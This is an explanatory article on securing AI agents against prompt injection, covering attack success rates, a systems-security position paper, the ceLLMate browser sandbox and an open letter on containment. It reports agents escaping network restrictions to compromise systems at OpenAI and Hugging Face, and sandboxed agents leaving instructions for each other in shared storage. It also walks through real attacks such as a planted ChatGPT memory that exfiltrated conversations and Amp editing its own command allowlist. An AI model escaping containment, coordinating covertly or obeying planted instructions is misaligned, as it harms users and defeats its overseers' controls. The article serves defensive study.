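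These findings are a reason to ask how a vendor obtained a low rate. For example, VentureBeat pointed out that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on injections through connected services in April 2026, it used attacks it already knew. An automated attacker like GPT-Red is a better test because it can find new attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed that near-zero rates have been misleading before, but they didn't break the models in the table, which came later, so we can't tell from their work whether the rate for Opus 5 is misleading too.

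The 129 browser scenarios are not a random sample of what Opus 5 will meet, and attackers will look for situations that the testers left out. Even in a random sample of that size, zero successful attacks would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar warning about its alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

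### What a small success rate means

An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser with safeguards. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.005)^n$$

For 100 attempts this is about 39%, and for 500 it is about 92%. The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others.

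Real attempts are not independent. If they had been, the 17.8% success rate for a single attack on Opus 4.6 in the screen-operating test would have grown to about 79% after eight attempts, but VentureBeat reports 78.6% after 200. Some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others, and repeating the same attack in a hard one achieved little. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%, so repeated attempts still helped attackers, though less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure might succeed more often than the formula predicts.

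The 2.0% for Opus 5 is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, so it should not go into the formula as the chance for each attempt. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.13% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 13%. That is much lower than 39%, though the two figures come from different tests. It is still a high risk if the agent can read a company's confidential files.

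Attackers can also target many people at once. If 10,000 agents read a malicious page and each has a 0.5% chance of following its instructions, the expected number of successes is 50. Because a page that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool others, the actual number could vary a lot, but the average would still be 50.

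## Should the model or the system around it carry security?

Better training can lower that average of 50. A vendor can also limit what a hijacked agent can do, so each successful attack causes less harm. Fernandes and his co-authors want both but think security should rest on the limits.

Operating systems restrict which files an ordinary program can open, without trying to establish whether the program is trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which Fernandes and his co-authors published in May 2026 and revised that autumn, applies the same approach to agents, treating the model as the untrusted program.

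The paper grew out of an earlier one that drew much of its material from a 2025 workshop on AI agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to be always helpful and harmless to writing software that is always helpful and harmless. People have tried to write such software for about 50 years, but computers still need operating systems to limit the damage from faulty programs.

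An agent acts by making requests, for example to open a file, run a command or contact a server. In the authors' design, a reference monitor like the one in FlowFence checks each request against a security policy, which consists of explicit rules from the user, an administrator or a developer. A malicious web page may cause the model to make a forbidden request, but it cannot change the rules. The authors don't count a blocked request as a security failure, even if an attacker has full control of the model.

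The monitor, the policy and the operating system belong to the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for security to hold. The model is outside it, and the authors treat the model as a possible attacker. They want the trusted parts to be small and purpose-built, because a large program gives an attacker more places to attack.

A vendor could use a second model as the monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues objected that even if the monitor refused 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker could still exploit the other 1%, and that nobody can prove a language model will always apply a rule.

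### Five principles and eleven attacks

The authors use five principles from older work on computer security to analyse eleven attacks on real products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and several coding agents. The table shows how many of the attacks they judged to violate each principle.

| Principle | Meaning | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
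| Tamper resistance | Nothing outside the trusted computing base can alter it | 2 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request, and no route avoids the check | 3 |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive information doesn't reach places the policy doesn't trust | 11 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people who misread prompts, set rules badly or write bugs | 2 |

Every attack violated at least two of them. The coding agent Amp, for instance, could edit the file that listed which commands it was allowed to run without asking. Another coding agent, Devin, had a tool for making a test server public, and nothing stopped the tool from exposing all of Devin's files.

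The counts are less exact than they appear. When the authors discuss an attack on the code editor Cursor, they name two principles that their table leaves out. Secure information flow covers all eleven attacks partly because the authors interpret it broadly, applying it both to secrets that leave a system and to a stranger's instructions that reach a powerful tool.

The attacks are not a random sample either. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, had reported ten of them. The attacks show that products fail in these ways, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

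### The ChatGPT memory attack

ChatGPT can save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. In 2024 Rehberger showed that a malicious document or website could plant a note through the Mac app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server.

One boundary that failed was between outside content and the saved notes. ChatGPT presumably treated the notes as the user's own preferences, so a web page should not have been able to write them. In the authors' terms, this was a failure of tamper resistance.

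The other lay between the app and the internet. The app would fetch an image from any server, even when the user's request didn't call for it, and the image's address could carry private text, as in the attack on Alice's cover letter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this a failure of both least privilege and secure information flow, though its table omits least privilege here.

Either boundary would have helped. With the notes protected, an attacker might still have stolen one conversation, but not the later ones. Blocking unknown servers would have kept conversations from leaving by this route, although a false note could still have distorted ChatGPT's answers.

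OpenAI's fix added a check on the addresses ChatGPT may connect to. Like Mistral's fix, this strengthens the internet boundary. Christodorescu and colleagues suggested asking the user to approve each note, as some other agents do. Software could try to filter out malicious notes instead, but telling a planted instruction from a real preference usually takes another learned model.

### Separating instructions from data

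The authors propose three mechanisms that they think would prevent a large share of such attacks, but each has an unsolved problem.

One approach is to separate instructions from data. Modern processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so outside data cannot run as a program. A language model has no equivalent, because it processes instructions and data as one stream. The authors conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past separation that depends on the model's training.

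Strict separation would also make agents less useful. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise issue 7745 on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent reads that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Text on a web page has changed what the agent does, as in a prompt injection, but here the user benefits. Agents also have to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use it.

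Browsers have a similar problem, because web pages load scripts from other sites. A browser can identify the address each script came from and run it with restricted powers. An agent often cannot identify where an instruction came from, and it cannot reliably give that instruction less authority than the user's.

Even if perfect separation made an agent ignore every instruction in a web page, the agent could still use false information from the page, such as a wrong account number, in a payment.

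### Turning wishes into rules

Another mechanism is a least-privilege policy written for each task. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 7745, the policy should let it open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else on GitLab. If the task changes after the agent has read untrusted material, the policy has to change too.

The authors want software to translate the user's words into formal rules and then verify the translation. Call the plain-language wishes *N* and the formal policy *P*. For every action *a* in every situation *s* the agent could reach, the two should agree:

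$$P \text{ allows } a \text{ in } s \iff N \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s$$

A computer can evaluate the left side but can't reliably evaluate the right side, because ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, "Don't share anything sensitive" does not define "sensitive", and what counts as sensitive may depend on who is asking and whom the agent is writing to.

The paper therefore looks for something weaker than full agreement. Developers could define terms such as "trusted site" beforehand, or restrict how people phrase requests so that the comparison becomes more reliable. Researchers could also try to limit how far the policy may stray from the request. None of this exists yet in a general form, so a monitor could perfectly enforce the wrong policy.

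### Tracking information through a model

The remaining mechanism is information-flow control, which Fernandes had used for smart homes in FlowFence.

It is harder to apply to an agent, because a model mixes its inputs. If it reads inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ* and writes an output *y*, nobody can yet say dependably which inputs shaped the output. The safe rule is to give the output every label:

$$L(y)=L(x_1)\cup L(x_2)\cup\cdots\cup L(x_n)$$

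Suppose an agent reads a medical letter and then writes to a restaurant to book a table for two. The message inherits the "medical" label, so a strict policy blocks it, even though it contains only a time and a number of guests. After enough reading, everything the agent writes carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one message from another.

Researchers could try to measure how much each input contributed, for example by removing the letter and checking whether the message changes, or by studying the model's internal workings. But such a measurement is an estimate, so a policy based on it would bring back some of the uncertainty that the monitor is designed to exclude.

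Existing systems also allow exceptions, in which someone approves the release of particular secrets or decides to trust a particular source. A digital signature can help by proving who wrote a set of instructions, but it doesn't prove that they are safe.

### ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents

Fernandes's group has built a system to secure agents that use a web browser. These agents click and type as a person would, which makes rules hard to write. A click at one spot on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. Forbidding an action, such as typing in a site's address, is not enough either. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to one site, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

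Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, put the check where the browser sends requests to a website. However an agent manages to press the "buy" button, the browser has to send Amazon a request to place an order, and ceLLMate can block that request. It works in four steps:

1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the requests their site accepts and what each one does.
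2. They, or another trusted party, write policies in those terms, such as allowing an order only if it costs less than a set amount.
3. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model picks the smallest set of policies that covers it, and the user confirms the choice.
4. A browser extension checks every request the agent's browser sends and refuses anything the chosen policies don't allow.

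The model that picks the policies receives only the user's request and the policies, not the web pages, so instructions on a page cannot influence its choice.

Meng and colleagues tested how well models selected policies for 209 tasks in shopping, travel and software development. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the wrong policies in two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in five and GPT-5.1 in eight. Some errors gave the agent too little access to finish the task, and others gave it more than it needed. In 32 shopping tasks, the models also had to fill in values such as a spending limit, and they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time.

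For the security test, the researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token, while the user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it. ceLLMate blocked all 12. The team used scripts because the attacks in the existing benchmark were too weak to test a defence properly. Those attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models.

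The 12 blocks show that the enforcement works, but every script needed an action the policy forbade. If the policy lets an agent comment on issues, ceLLMate will not stop it from posting an insult or a secret in a comment. The researchers left out the benchmark's Reddit attacks because most of them misused the ordinary ability to post.

The extension added little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it and 14.94 seconds with a 100-entry sitemap, an increase of 7.25%. With 300 entries, the increase was 15%. The manual work is a bigger drawback. The team wrote its GitLab sitemap by hand, and every other site would need its own, updated whenever the site changes. Where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, users have the same protection as before.

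Users also have to be more precise. ceLLMate refuses "purchase a coffee maker" because the request names no website. The study did not measure how much ordinary work an agent could still finish under these rules across many sites, so the loss in usefulness is largely unknown.

### Are outside controls worth the cost?

Those who favour better training can argue that this drawback will decide the matter. An agent is valuable because it can handle tasks that nobody planned in detail, and strict rules take away some of that freedom. People also switch off protections that slow them down. The attack on Cursor worked only if a developer had already disabled some or all of its approval prompts. Anthropic points out that as agents learn to do work that once took a whole team, people also lose more by not using them.

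Fernandes and his co-authors concede that controls outside the model can take engineering effort and make the system slower and less useful. But they argue that a model's guess about what the user meant should not authorise an action on its own. The guess may be wrong even without an attacker, and a small change to the input can alter it. They would let the model interpret the request and plan, while separate software limits what the plan can access. A system called CaMeL already works roughly like this, by running the model's plan through an interpreter that enforces a policy.

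This argument is persuasive for an agent that can move money or delete a company's files. It is less persuasive for one that can only read public web pages, where the rules might do more harm than the attacks. The paper gives no general estimate of how much harm the rules do, and whether they are worthwhile probably depends on the product.

### Will capable agents break out?

A more basic objection is that a capable enough agent will find a hole in whatever confines it. The position paper cites Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, for this concern. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for each other in shared storage. Personal agents similarly share email and documents, and Green thinks a self-spreading attack could pass between agents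 through these.

A real case also supports the objection. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal evaluations had escaped their network restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Fernandes and his co-authors reply that the confinement lacked complete mediation because it restricted direct connections but left an indirect route through a shared service. They conclude that builders must apply the principles to the whole boundary, including shared services, rather than give up on containment.

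The diagnosis is fair, but a defender could say something similar after any escape. Engineers need to find the indirect routes before an agent does, which the authors admit is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. A small monitor is easier to check, but an agent that does useful work usually needs some of the large services too.

They do identify an advantage that outside rules have over training. If the monitor works, removing a permission can never unblock something the old rules blocked, whereas retraining a model doesn't guarantee this.

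Green's example points to a different weakness, since each message between the agents might be permitted on its own. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that security depends on an agent's behaviour over time, not on single actions. Meng and colleagues found a small version of this problem. A rule that limits each order to $50 still allows two orders of $49, so they added an optional counter that can limit the agent to one order.

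### Who decides what an agent may do?

Every policy also needs a person to say what they want, and some researchers think this is the harder problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products, all of which relied on people in some way. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules. None asked users to label data by how much they trusted it, though this is one way to supply the labels that information-flow control needs.

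The three researchers argue that no model can supply an intention that the user never expressed. They also think the current ways of asking users what they want are bad. A single coding task can trigger dozens of approval requests, and people learn to click "OK" without reading. Clicking "always allow" stops the requests, but it widens the agent's permissions, and products rarely narrow them again. Most users cannot write formal rules, and software that writes the rules for them makes mistakes. In one system they cite, the generated rules covered only about 71% of the needed constraints.

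They treat the popularity of human approval as evidence that it works better than the alternatives. That inference is weak, since approval could also be popular because a button is easy to build and research on trust labels for agents is recent. Their evidence about fatigue is more convincing, and it fits with the 2016 smart-home study, in which most users missed the risk in a battery monitor.

Fernandes and his co-authors accept much of this. Their "human weak link" principle assumes that people will approve things they shouldn't, and they reject asking users to confirm every page an agent visits. ceLLMate asks users once per task, in plain language, to confirm policies that specialists wrote beforehand. That should be less tiring than dozens of prompts, but Meng and colleagues did not test whether users notice when the model has picked a policy that is too permissive. Models sometimes pick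 such policies, so the protection depends partly on the user's confirmation.

### Deceptive models and the October 2026 letter

The position applies to an agent's actions, whatever their cause. A monitor that blocks the deletion of a project will block it whether an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims prompted the request. But Fernandes and his co-authors say they do not address how to remove deceptive behaviour from models, or the wider question of existential risk. An agent allowed to write reports can write a misleading one without making a forbidden request.

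Fernandes has since signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which gives work on the model equal weight. The letter had 420 signatories by 13 October, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It followed several disclosures that AI models had escaped poorly isolated environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The signatories say such incidents can be read as evidence of careless security or of the need for better alignment, meaning training that makes models behave as intended. They ask for both alignment research and stronger containment.

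The signatories' most immediate demand is that organisations developing, testing or deploying models capable of cyberattacks initially keep them disconnected from the internet by default. This is far stricter than anything in ceLLMate, and an agent that orders pizza could not work under it. For models that do go online, the signatories want the range of permitted actions to depend on how well people can predict the model's behaviour. They consider that ability limited at present.

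They also call for an international body to set standards for alignment and for containment that allows some outside access. Reuters put this proposal in the headline of *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Organisations would have to report containment failures to the body, which would record them, and the reports would eventually become public.
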